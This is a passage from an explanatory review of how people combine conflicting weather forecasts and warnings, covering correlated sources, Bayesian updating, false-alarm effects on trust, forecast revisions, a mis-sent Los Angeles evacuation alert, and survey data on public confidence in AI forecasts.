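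Neither of the two main experiments attributed its warnings or forecasts to an official source. The Swiss warnings came from "provider A" and "provider B", and the American forecasts came from invented companies. The Swiss survey's welcome page said that MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, had given technical support, which may have made both warnings seem somewhat more authoritative. But respondents had no reason to think either was the official warning.

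Labelling the sources could change the results considerably. If people knew the severe warning came from the national weather service, they might discount a milder one from an app. Or they might discount the official warning if they thought the service exaggerated to avoid blame. Weyrich and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a disagreement may depend on which sources disagree.

*Exploring the Role of Conflicting Information on Severe Weather Risk Perception* (Casteel, 2016) comes closer to the boat party's situation. It was motivated by concern that people may see an official warning contradicted, for example on social media, by a source they consider more authoritative or better informed. Participants read a tornado warning, sometimes with potentially conflicting information, and rated the risk and how likely they were to protect themselves. This is close to the ideal experiment,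 but the text is a conference abstract that describes the design and gives no results.

Williams, in the 2020 dissertation *Should Severe Weather Graphics Wear a Uniform*, experimented with the official map that the US Storm Prediction Center uses to show the risk of severe thunderstorms. Local television stations often redraw this map with their own colours, risk categories and wording, so viewers can see several versions of the same forecast. Williams found that a station could move the logo or legend without harm, but changing the colours or risk areas affected how much danger people saw, how uncertain they felt and whether they intended to look for more information. This fits the Swiss result for mismatched maps and suggests that a broadcaster can weaken or strengthen an official message without meaning to contradict it.

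Su and colleagues cite research on African Americans who did not leave New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which suggested that inconsistent evacuation orders contributed to their reluctance to go. Because the study was qualitative, it can't show how many more people would have left if the orders had been consistent. But these people had far more at stake than a barbecue or two dollars, and here too disagreement seems to have been a reason to stay put.

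## How much weight each source deserves

The students who saw two differing snow forecasts gave estimates that were, on average, almost exactly halfway between them. Whether halfway is a good estimate depends on how large each forecaster's errors usually are. The second forecast helps less if the two forecasters tend to make the same errors.

### Combining two numerical forecasts

Suppose neither forecaster tends to guess high or low. Their typical errors (standard deviations) are s₁ and s₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if one forecaster's error gives no clue to the other's, and close to 1 if they nearly always miss in the same direction and in proportion. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the combination is

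V = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρs₁s₂

The last term is the price of shared mistakes. Setting the derivative of V with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the first forecast:

w = (s₂² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

For two equally accurate forecasters, this weight is one half, so the midpoint is the best estimate. The correlation determines only how much the second forecast helps, because V becomes s²(1 + ρ)/2. If each forecast has a typical error of 2 inches, averaging them reduces it to about 1.4 inches when their errors are independent, but only to about 1.95 inches when the errors correlate at 0.9.

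Further forecasts don't help much either. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula by Clemen and Winkler for the number of independent sources that k equally accurate, correlated ones are worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones, and a hundred with a correlation of 0.5 are worth slightly less than two. Apps that start from the same public data could easily have correlations in this range, but users have no practical way to find out.

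Unequal accuracy complicates matters. Say a weather service has a typical error of 2 inches and an app has one of 3 inches.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the app | Typical error with best weights | Typical error of a plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.31 | 1.66 in | 1.80 in |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.96 in | 2.18 in |
| 0.67 | 0 | 2.00 in | 2.29 in |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 1.76 in | 2.44 in |

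When the sources' errors are independent, a plain average is nearly as good as the best weights. But once the correlation between their errors passes 0.25, averaging does worse than using the service alone.

The negative weight in the last row is correct. If the service forecasts 10 inches and the app 13, the best estimate at that correlation is about 8 inches, below both forecasts. The two usually miss in the same direction and the app misses by more, so a higher figure from the app is evidence that both are too high. Hardly anyone would reason this way about snow, and doing so would be risky, because those weights would produce a typical error of 2.85 inches if the true correlation were 0.5. Someone who doesn't know the correlation would do better to ignore the app.

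### Combining two warnings

Warnings are yes-or-no, so they call for Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of an event given new evidence. Suppose, in an invented case, that 100 of 1,000 occasions are stormy and 900 are calm. The official service warns of 80% of storms and gives false alarms on 10% of calm occasions (its false-positive rate). The app warns of 90% of storms and gives false alarms on 30% of calm occasions. Assume also that their errors are independent given the outcome, so the app is equally likely to miss a storm whether or not the service caught it, and equally likely to give a false alarm on a calm occasion whether or not the service did.

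| | Storm | No storm | Chance of a storm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both warn | 72 | 27 | 73% |
| Only the official service warns | 8 | 63 | 11% |
| Only the app warns | 18 | 243 | 7% |
| Neither warns | 2 | 567 | 0.4% |

For a person who sees only the official warning and doesn't check the app, the chance of a storm is 80/170, or 47%, because the service warns on 80 stormy occasions and 90 calm ones. A school with a threshold of one third should therefore close on the official warning alone, but stay open if the head teacher also checks the app and finds no warning. The boat party, with its threshold of 5%, should cancel if either source warns.

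The fall from 47% to 11% is surprisingly large for an app with so many false alarms. The calculation is easier to follow in odds, the chance of a storm divided by the chance of no storm:

new odds = old odds × (how often the source does this before a storm / how often it does this on calm occasions)

The odds of a storm start at 1 to 9. The official warning multiplies them by 80/10, or 8. The app shows no warning before 10% of storms and on 70% of calm occasions, so the lack of a warning divides the odds by 7 and nearly cancels the official warning. The app warns so readily that its warnings only multiply the odds by 3, which makes the lack of a warning more informative.

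That holds only if the app would have warned of this particular storm. If the app doesn't cover the hazard, it is silent whether or not a squall is coming, so its silence is no evidence and the chance stays at 47%. Or suppose the app covers the hazard badly: its 90% detection rate comes mostly from broad bands of rain, and it detects only half of sudden squalls. Its silence then lowers the chance only from 47% to 39%, and the school should close.

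An app that copies the official feed can differ from it only through a delay or a fault. During an official warning, the chance should therefore again be 47%, whether the app repeats the warning or stays silent. Someone who mistook the app for an independent, equally accurate service would multiply the odds by 8 twice when both gave a warning, and arrive at 88%.

Most apps probably fall between a copy of the service and an independent source. Suppose the app's overall rates are unchanged, but it also warns on 60% of the service's false alarms and 95% of the storms the service catches. The chance of a storm when both warn drops from 73% to 58%, while the chance when only the service warns drops from 11% to 10%. In this case, shared errors make agreement less informative but leave disagreement about as informative as before.

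### Averaging and confidence

Budescu (2010), in *Confidence in Aggregation of Opinions from Multiple Sources*, describes a model in which people average their sources and become less confident as the perceived variance of the result rises.

Averaging works better for forecasts of snow depth than for warnings. In the invented case, the official warning alone implies a 47% chance of a storm and the app's warning alone implies 25%. Their average is 36%, about half the correct figure of 73%. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe this mistake more generally. They write that people don't recognise that two weak signs of a rare event are strong evidence together. For example, if an event has a 1% chance and two independent sources each detect 80% of such events with an 8% false-positive rate, one warning raises the chance to 9% and two raise it to 50%.

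Averaging can also be exactly right. Suppose storms come on 10% of days and two good forecasters each give a 70% chance for Saturday. The combined chance is 70% if both used the same evidence, but 98% if their evidence was entirely separate, and nobody can tell which case applies from the two forecasts alone.

Budescu and Yu (2006), in *To Bayes or Not to Bayes?*, compared people's judgements with simple averaging and with a version of Bayes' rule that treats advisers as independent. Participants made many decisions using forecasts from two or three advisers, who each had access to several pieces of relevant information. Their judgements were closest to averaging overall, and averaging predicted them well when advisers disagreed. When advisers gave extreme forecasts that agreed closely, judgements moved towards the Bayesian answer. A judgement more extreme than the average is sensible if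 the advisers used separate evidence, but it exaggerates the risk if they agree because they used the same evidence.

Experiments suggest that people's confidence responds to some of the features that should affect it. Budescu and Rantilla (2000), in *Confidence in aggregation of expert opinions*, studied people who received probability forecasts from several equally good experts. Their model relates confidence to the number of experts, the amount of information behind the forecasts, how much of it the experts share, and how much their opinions differ. Two experiments supported the model's main predictions about the direction of these effects, though not necessarily about their size.

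Budescu, Rantilla and colleagues (2003), in *The effects of asymmetry among advisors on the aggregation of their opinions*, then gave people advisers who differed in how much information they had and how accurate they had been in the past. People's final estimates resembled a weighted average, with more weight on the better-informed and more accurate advisers. So people don't always weight advisers equally, at least when they can see who has the better record. But they may still give the better adviser too little weight. In the London study of risk estimates, students favoured the more accurate adviser, but by far less than its record deserved.

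People do worst at accounting for correlation between sources. In three studies reported in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, Budescu and Yu (2007) varied how strongly the underlying pieces of information were correlated. They expected this to affect people's confidence, but it didn't. The best predictors of confidence were how predictable the event seemed, how much the advisers agreed and how confident the advisers said they were. The proposed explanation is "system neglect", a tendency to attend to the signals and overlook the process that generated them.

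Judging forecasts by how closely they agree has a serious weakness, because correlated errors also produce agreement. Two forecasters with typical errors of 2 inches will differ by about 2.8 inches on average if their errors are independent, but by only 0.9 inches if the errors correlate at 0.9. The second pair looks about three times as consistent, yet its average is less accurate. People who judge by agreement will therefore be more confident in the less accurate pair.

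### When people know that sources overlap

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people would correct for overlap if someone explained it to them. Participants at the University of Bonn, mostly students, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an estimate.

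One group saw all four estimates, which in one task were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The other group saw computer A's estimate of 12 and its average with each of the other three computers' estimates, which were 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, since anyone could undo the averaging (2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9). Participants knew how the numbers were produced and had to answer questions about this correctly before starting.

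The best estimate for both groups was 7.75, the mean of the four original figures. Someone who simply averaged the second set of numbers would answer 9.88, because A's estimate enters that average four times. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Answers differed significantly in this direction in nine of the ten tasks.

Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 for people who saw the averages, on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. Few people were near that figure, as most corrected either almost completely or hardly at all. The overlap lowered average earnings by about €2.70, nearly half of what participants could typically earn beyond their attendance fee. Tripling the rewards made people take longer but didn't improve their answers.

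The arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The median fell to 0 when there were only two computers and one average. It was 0.25 with two computers and three intermediaries passing on averages, which required the same arithmetic but gave people more to look at. When people faced both the overlapping and the separate version, which drew attention to the difference, the vast majority answered correctly.

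Encouragingly, a person comparing one official forecast with one app is in a situation something like the simple version. But participants knew how every number was calculated, while app users rarely know how much of the official forecast has gone into theirs. They are also unlikely to learn it from experience. In the example above, people who double-counted A's estimate happened to come closer to the true number of items, 10. In related market experiments, Enke and Zimmermann gave participants extensive feedback after every round and saw little or no learning.

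People seem to have similar trouble with written reports. In the four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether its sources were independent or shared an origin. According to Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*, researchers at the University of New South Wales replicated this with articles about a fictional tax policy. They also looked at whether people assume that different experts share data or methods anyway.

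We can't tell from equal confidence which group was wrong. People may give copies too much credit, or they may suspect that all sources overlap and give independent ones too little. For weather apps, that suspicion would often be correct.

### AI systems that count copies

An AI assistant answering a question about a storm may read several web pages, some of which repeat a single original report. Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. That is a lower bound, because the sample left out many articles that could have matched those in it.

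They then gave four AI models news reports containing false claims about invented people. The table shows how often each model judged the claims true.

| AI model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

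The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies of a report as confirmation even with the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note but discounted the copies too much. Three copies should count the same as one report, but it accepted fewer claims with three copies than the 64% it had accepted with one report. All four models are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

Repeated information can get too much weight even when it is reworded. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial questions. Paraphrases of a single document reversed 70% to 77% of the answers, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents.

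Newer models can recognise that sources share an origin and still count them as independent. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers, where several publications can report one clinical trial. In the three original test cases, GPT-5.5 was right every time when asked directly which of two papers came from a separate trial, but when asked in a separate session to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support every time. An instruction to group papers by trial removed the error in two later test cases.

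Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found the same gap for sources' past accuracy. They gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol both identified the better source every time. Yet swapping the two records changed GPT-5.4's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 100 for GPT-6 Sol. All else being equal, always siding with the better record seems right. But GPT-6 Sol was less consistent about whether reports had separate origins, which shifted its choices by 42 points in one set-up and by less than 1 in another.

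Asking several assistants is not a reliable remedy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three AI agents that share a model family or a document collection may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages appear to.

Telling an AI system to count each source once is not enough either. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports, three from each of two sources, along with the exact probabilities needed to combine them. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if their errors were independent, about 1.7 if the errors correlated at 0.3, and one if the reports were exact copies. When errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku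 5.5's answers worse when errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. Two apps that add their own modelling to the same public data fall between independent sources and exact copies, so the second app adds some information, but less than the first.

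## How false alarms, missed events and changed forecasts alter trust

To weigh two sources well, a person needs to know how often each has been right. Few people look up a source's record, so most learn from what happens after its forecasts and warnings. They can learn a lot this way about how accurate next-day rain forecasts are, but very little about the accuracy of tornado warnings.

### Learning from outcomes

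In the snow experiment with two forecasters, students' trust was more than a point lower on a six-point scale after a wrong forecast than after a right one. These changes can cancel out over time. At the end, Su and colleagues asked each student to rate the last two forecasters they had used. The two had been right equally often, and both received an average rating of 2.99.

Those students saw the exact snowfall after every decision, but people who receive a tornado warning get much poorer feedback. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) note in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that nobody tells the American public when a tornado warning was false, or why. The National Weather Service counts a warning as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area while the warning is in force. By that standard, about 26% of tornado warnings in the preceding five years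 were correct. If each of those tornadoes damaged 1% of the warned area, a given household would suffer damage after about one warning in 385, and judging by its own experience, it would think almost every warning was false. News of damage across town can correct that impression, much as people forgive a rain forecast when the rain falls nearby.

Most people's experience of rare events also understates the risk. If each of ten warnings carries a 5% chance of damage to a particular home, 60% of households will get through all ten unharmed, while 9% will suffer damage at least twice. In the doctoral dissertation *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) cites evidence that people judge rare events less likely when they learn about them from experience than when someone tells them the probability.

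Taking precautions can also hide the outcome. If the friends cancel their boat trip, they lose the deposit and never learn whether they would have coped with the squall. A family that evacuates and returns to a dry house may call the warning false, even if the flood stopped at the end of the road.

Even a household that recorded every outcome correctly could not detect small differences between sources. Suppose it wants only a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the two false alarm ratios are p₁ and p₂, the number of warnings it needs from each source is about

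(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A household would need about 2,200 warnings from each source to tell a false alarm ratio of 64% from one of 68%. In Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a study of the southeastern United States, respondents' counties had averaged about 12.6 tornado warnings in five years. At that rate, the household would need nearly 900 years. Telling a ratio of 40% from one of 80% would take about 20 warnings from each source, or about eight years.

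### A laboratory test of the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a tendency to discount warnings after repeated false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested it with students who played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, salting the roads cost $1,000, and not salting them cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 20%.

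Most students saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computerised aid, which recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached a threshold that differed between groups. Temperatures fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The results below come from LeClerc's fuller account and cover the 323 students who received advice.

| Aid's threshold | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Missed freezes | Money left if a student always followed it | Trust (1–6) | Compliance |
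| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $14,000 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $15,000 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $10,000 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $0 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than the decisions of a comparison group that never saw it. Students whose aid used the 10% threshold complied less than those whose aid used the 20% threshold, and they made worse decisions. The effect was moderate. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the researchers called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" to people's failure to heed warnings.

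No student could have distinguished a false-alarm ratio of 64% from one of 68% over 60 nights. They may instead have noticed nine more nights of wasted salt, or realised that an aid that recommends salting on 56 nights out of 60 gives little information. The lower threshold added 11 recommendations to salt, but only two of those nights (18%) brought freezing temperatures. That rate is slightly too low to justify salting, so some of the students who disregarded the advice may have been using good judgement.

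Students rated the aid with the 40% threshold at least as trustworthy as the one with the 20% threshold. The 40% aid gave few false alarms, but it missed 11 of 18 freezes, and following it would have used up the students' entire budget. A provider that cuts false alarms by raising its threshold can therefore gain trust while its advice gets worse.

Telling students the probability of freezing helped more than cutting false alarms. With the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected expense of students' decisions from $1,050 to $991 a night, where perfect use of the forecasts would have cost $920. Raising the threshold to 30% instead, without showing a probability, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decisions. (A later section takes up the general case for probabilities.)

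People can give up on advice quickly. In an earlier version of the task, nearly 60% of the aid's recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students stopped following it after an average of only three nights. The order of errors may also matter. When less accurate forecasts came first, students did not regain their trust after the forecasts improved. A new app that happens to make inaccurate forecasts in its first month could face the same problem.

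### Tornado warnings outside the laboratory

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter. They compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found more deaths and injuries where the local false alarm ratio was higher, after controlling for other factors such as the tornado's strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

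Fairly small changes in behaviour could produce the lower figure. Suppose half of the people in a tornado's path take shelter, and those who don't are five times as likely to die. If the share who shelter falls from 50% to 40%, deaths rise by 13%. But to raise deaths by 29%, the share would have to fall to about 28%. That is a large drop to attribute to false alarms. Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether anyone sheltered, so unmeasured differences between areas could explain part of the result.

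*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined the steps between a warning error and a person's decision by matching a large survey with the Weather Service's records. A conference abstract by Ripberger and colleagues (2013) describes a September 2012 survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. People's actual experience of warnings partly explained how accurate they thought the system was. Those who thought it more accurate trusted the Weather Service more, and those who trusted it more were more likely to say they would protect themselves when asked to imagine a warning. We would expect these results if false alarms erode trust, but trust could also lead people to remember warnings as accurate.

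Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people within a few weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had done. For each ten-point rise in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that someone had taken any protective action fell by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, fell by about 39%. Yet once the researchers controlled for other factors, the county's ratio didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, though most of the areas had ratios above 50%.

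Trainor and colleagues rightly urge caution about this result. The response rate was 11%. The 17 events give at most 17 different county ratios, so the study has much less evidence about the effect of false alarms than a reader might expect from 804 interviews, and a few unusual counties could have produced the result.

Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the summer of 2016. A ten-point rise in a county's false alarm ratio was associated with 3% to 6% higher odds of acting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking action. Respondents' estimates of how common false alarms were had no relation to the actual ratio in their county. Their average estimate was 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the average ratio was about 87%. This gap is hard to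 interpret because 0 meant "never" and 100 meant "certainly", so an answer of 39 needn't mean 39% of warnings.

### Why the findings differ

People define "false alarm" differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning that didn't come true. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and some of them spoke of lies. About 7% meant a siren test or malfunction. Someone who counts only warnings issued without good cause could truthfully say that false alarms are rare in a county where three-quarters of warnings are not followed by a tornado. These differences may explain why people's answers are so weakly related to official false-alarm ratios, and they make survey questions about "false alarms" a poor test of whether people learn from false alarms.

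Habit might explain how a county's false-alarm record could affect behaviour but not beliefs. A person who has sat in the basement for nothing five times may stop going without working out what share of warnings is false. The link between false alarms and behaviour could also come from some other difference between counties. For example, if places with many false alarms also tend to have weaker tornadoes, residents may shelter less because they have less to fear.

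Lim and colleagues' surveys could have missed a real effect. Thirty per cent of their respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been a false alarm, so false-alarm ratios varied little. With only a dozen or so warnings per county, chance would also account for roughly two-fifths to half of that variation, making any true effect look only about half its real size. The question about behaviour was also looser, since it counted collecting supplies as action and wasn't about one recent warning.

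Some people don't resent false alarms. Lim and colleagues' respondents said they felt much more relief and gratitude after one than during the warning, and no more anger. Asked how they would react to future warnings, 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, and 44% said they would be more critical, so some agreed with both. LeClerc cites research on hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily were willing to evacuate again. He also cites research linking tolerance of false alarms to recognising what caused them. The cause is obvious when a hurricane turns away at the last moment, but it may be hard to recognise when a tornado never forms, because there may be no trace of what happened.

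Most of this evidence is consistent with a modest cry-wolf effect on behaviour. Such an effect would be hard to detect in surveys but could still cause deaths when a violent tornado hits a town.

### When a weaker response is a mistake

People should trust warnings less if they are less often right, but they don't always need to act differently. The boat party, whose threshold for cancelling is a 5% risk, should keep cancelling when warned until more than 95% of warnings are false alarms.

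Sheltering from a tornado is worthwhile at even higher ratios because it takes so little time. Suppose 13% of warnings are correct, as in the counties Lim and colleagues studied, a tornado hits 1% of the warned area, and 1% of unsheltered people in its path die. Someone who ignores a warning then has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of dying. For a person with 40 years left to live, that is an average loss of more than four hours of life, compared with perhaps 20 minutes in the basement. These figures are rough, but the difference is large. Someone who stops sheltering because most warnings are false may have judged the warnings' accuracy correctly and still be relying on them too little.

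Raising the threshold for warnings reduces false alarms but causes more missed events, which also damage trust. Lim and colleagues report that the survey by Ripberger and colleagues linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust and weaker intentions to respond. In the salting experiment, raising the threshold from 20% to 40% removed 21 false alarms but added nine missed freezes, each of which cost far more than a wasted load of salt. In 2009, Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning time affect casualties about equally, so the Weather Service could not expect to save lives just by warning more or less readily. Simmons still sees merit in reducing false alarms, he told The Christian Science Monitor in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. By those estimates, though, later and missed warnings would roughly cancel the gain unless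 forecasters also got better at telling which storms will produce a tornado.

### Forecasts that change from day to day

A forecaster can also lose trust before the event by changing the forecast. In October 2016, forecasters warned on a Wednesday that historic winds could strike western Washington State that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was clearly falling, but they didn't promptly downgrade the public forecast. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics across the country accused them of gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, use this case to show what can happen when forecasters put consistency first.

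In three experiments, almost 700 students in all did the school-closure task. A single provider forecast Wednesday's snowfall on Monday and again on Tuesday. The second forecast either matched the first or differed from it, usually by two inches, and proved either exactly right or two inches off. Students rated their trust from 1 to 6 after learning the outcome.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
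| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast stayed the same | 3.21 | 3.32 | 3.40 |
| Forecast changed | 3.07 | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| Final forecast right | 3.35 | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Final forecast wrong | 2.93 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| Changed, and right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Stayed the same, and wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |

Incorrect forecasts reduced trust more than changed forecasts did, though the gap narrowed in the third experiment. That experiment was the fairest comparison in one respect, because every change and every error crossed the six-inch threshold for closing the school. But whenever a changed forecast proved wrong in that experiment, Monday's forecast had been exactly right, which may have made the provider seem partly accurate.

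The last two rows matter most to a forecaster who has new information on Tuesday. Students trusted a provider that changed its forecast and was right more than one that kept its forecast and was wrong, although in the third experiment the difference could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with thunderstorm and snow forecasts, people also trusted forecasts more when they stayed the same (Losee and Joslyn, 2018). So revising a forecast seems to reduce trust somewhat, but refusing to revise it probably reduces trust at least as much once the weather arrives.

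When the forecasts differed, students sensibly treated Tuesday's as a replacement for Monday's. A one-inch rise in Tuesday's figure raised their own estimates by about 0.8 inches, while a one-inch rise in Monday's raised them by at most 0.13 inches. Students had given roughly equal weight to two simultaneous forecasts. They also became more cautious when the forecast changed. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed the school 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it hadn't.

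A service that avoids revisions gives up accuracy, and the loss is easy to calculate. If Tuesday's forecast makes full use of everything known on Monday, then

(Monday's typical error)² = (Tuesday's typical error)² + (typical revision)²

Suppose a forecast's typical error is 3 inches on Monday and 2 inches on Tuesday. The typical revision is then about 2.2 inches. A service that keeps publishing Monday's figure has a typical error of 3 inches instead of 2. If it moves only halfway to Tuesday's figure, its typical error is about 2.3 inches.

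Moving a forecast only halfway to the new estimate also makes later changes predictable. People tend to expect a forecast that has risen from four inches to six to keep rising, according to research that Burgeno and Joslyn cite. That is a mistake if the service publishes its best estimate each time, because the estimate already includes any further rise the service expects. But if the service releases its revisions in stages, people are right to expect another change in the same direction, and a careful user would learn to rely on where the forecast seems to be heading instead of the official figure.

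The experiments probably understate how disruptive a changed forecast can be in practice. Students saw only one revision and decided after seeing it. A family that has already driven 200 miles inland, or a school that has told parents it will close, can't adjust as easily, and some people will see the first forecast but miss the second. These are reasons to tell people early that a forecast may change, but they don't justify withholding a better one.

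### An evacuation alert sent to the wrong people

Some false alarms come from sending a warning to the wrong people rather than from a failed prediction. On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, an emergency alert about the Kenneth Fire went to all of Los Angeles County, which has more than nine million residents. It announced an evacuation warning "in your area", but officials had meant it only for Calabasas and Agoura Hills, as Shi (2025) recounts in *Storms in the Screenome*, a Stanford thesis on how people get weather information from their phones.

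A congressional inquiry traced the fault to a private company that supplied the alert technology. Robert Garcia, the congressman who published its findings that May, said the county had acted quickly to correct the mistake, but technical errors also caused repeat false messages. He noted that the alert could have named the places at risk. If it had, many recipients could have seen at once that it wasn't meant for them. He also called for location-aware maps in mobile alerts by December 2026.

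Garcia warned that such mistakes erode trust and may lead people to play down or ignore later alerts. That is plausible, but the findings Shi summarises cover the technology, the county's response and the wording, not how people behaved afterwards. The salting experiment is a poor guide to that behaviour, because its students received dozens of false alarms from an aid whose predictions were often wrong, while the Los Angeles warning was about a real fire and was correct for the people it was meant for.

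The mistake was therefore a reason to doubt the delivery system, but gave little reason to doubt the officials' judgement of fires. The sensible response would be to check the location on the next alert and leave if it matched. But recipients saw only an official message that proved false, and couldn't tell whether to blame the officials or the company's software. Commercial software that most recipients don't know exists can in this way reduce their trust in official warnings.

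## Whether people trust forecasts and alerts made by AI

Unlike the recipients of the false Los Angeles alert, people asked about AI weather forecasts usually have to judge something they have never knowingly used. In August 2026, the Met Office published a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults that compared its existing physics-based forecasts with forecasts AI might produce in future. According to the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*, respondents rated how confident they would be in using each kind for everyday and high-stakes decisions, and how accurate they thought each was for daily and severe weather.

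| | Physics-based forecasts | AI forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident using them for decisions | about 80% | about 40% |
| Very confident | 30% | 11% |
| Think they are accurate | about 78% | about 45% |
| Don't know how accurate they are | under 1% | about 20% |

The "very confident" figures come from TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather*, which gives the overall shares of confident people as 87.7% and 49.4%. These two shares are higher than the Met Office's rounded figures, but the gap between them is close to 40 percentage points in both sources.

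About a third of the gap in perceived accuracy between AI and physics-based weather forecasts comes from people who had no opinion. Without the "don't know" answers reported in the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, about 56% of respondents rated AI forecasts accurate and about 79% rated physics-based ones accurate, a gap of 23 percentage points instead of 33.

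Overall ratings varied little with the stakes or the type of weather. About 78% rated physics-based forecasts accurate for daily weather, and about as many did for severe weather. Lee and See would say this trust has poor specificity, because a forecast of tomorrow's temperature is much more dependable than a forecast of where a thunderstorm will strike.

### What the respondents had in mind

Many respondents may have been thinking of chatbots when they rated AI. Higgs (2026), writing for the University of Reading, observes that the public now associates AI with systems like ChatGPT, which take in and produce text. AI weather models work very differently, so seeing a chatbot invent a book title teaches a person little about them.

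Other surveys also suggest that people know little about AI in forecasting. Bitterman, in *Preliminary analysis of AI quesions from WW25*, reports on more than 1,200 people who answered questions about using AI for a weather task. About two-thirds were at most slightly familiar with AI's use in weather. In their comments, around 50 people said they didn't know enough about AI, and around 30 simply said they didn't trust it. One opponent worried that AI "can make mistakes where a person would be more cautious". This worry is partly about when to warn, which is separate from how well a model predicts the weather.

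People can be unwilling to depend on AI forecasts and still want forecasters to use AI. A National Academies slide presentation cites a Pew Research Center finding that 74% of people think AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather. That finding is compatible with the British survey, in which most people wouldn't confidently base a decision on an AI forecast.

The comparison in the British survey was also uneven. Respondents already knew physics-based forecasts as a finished service, which human forecasters adjust and which has used machine learning for years, but they had to imagine the AI forecasts. The Met Office expects to combine the two approaches, so its users may never have to choose between them. People who use The Weather Company's app already rely on AI to combine the models behind its forecasts.

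### Whether the gap is under-trust

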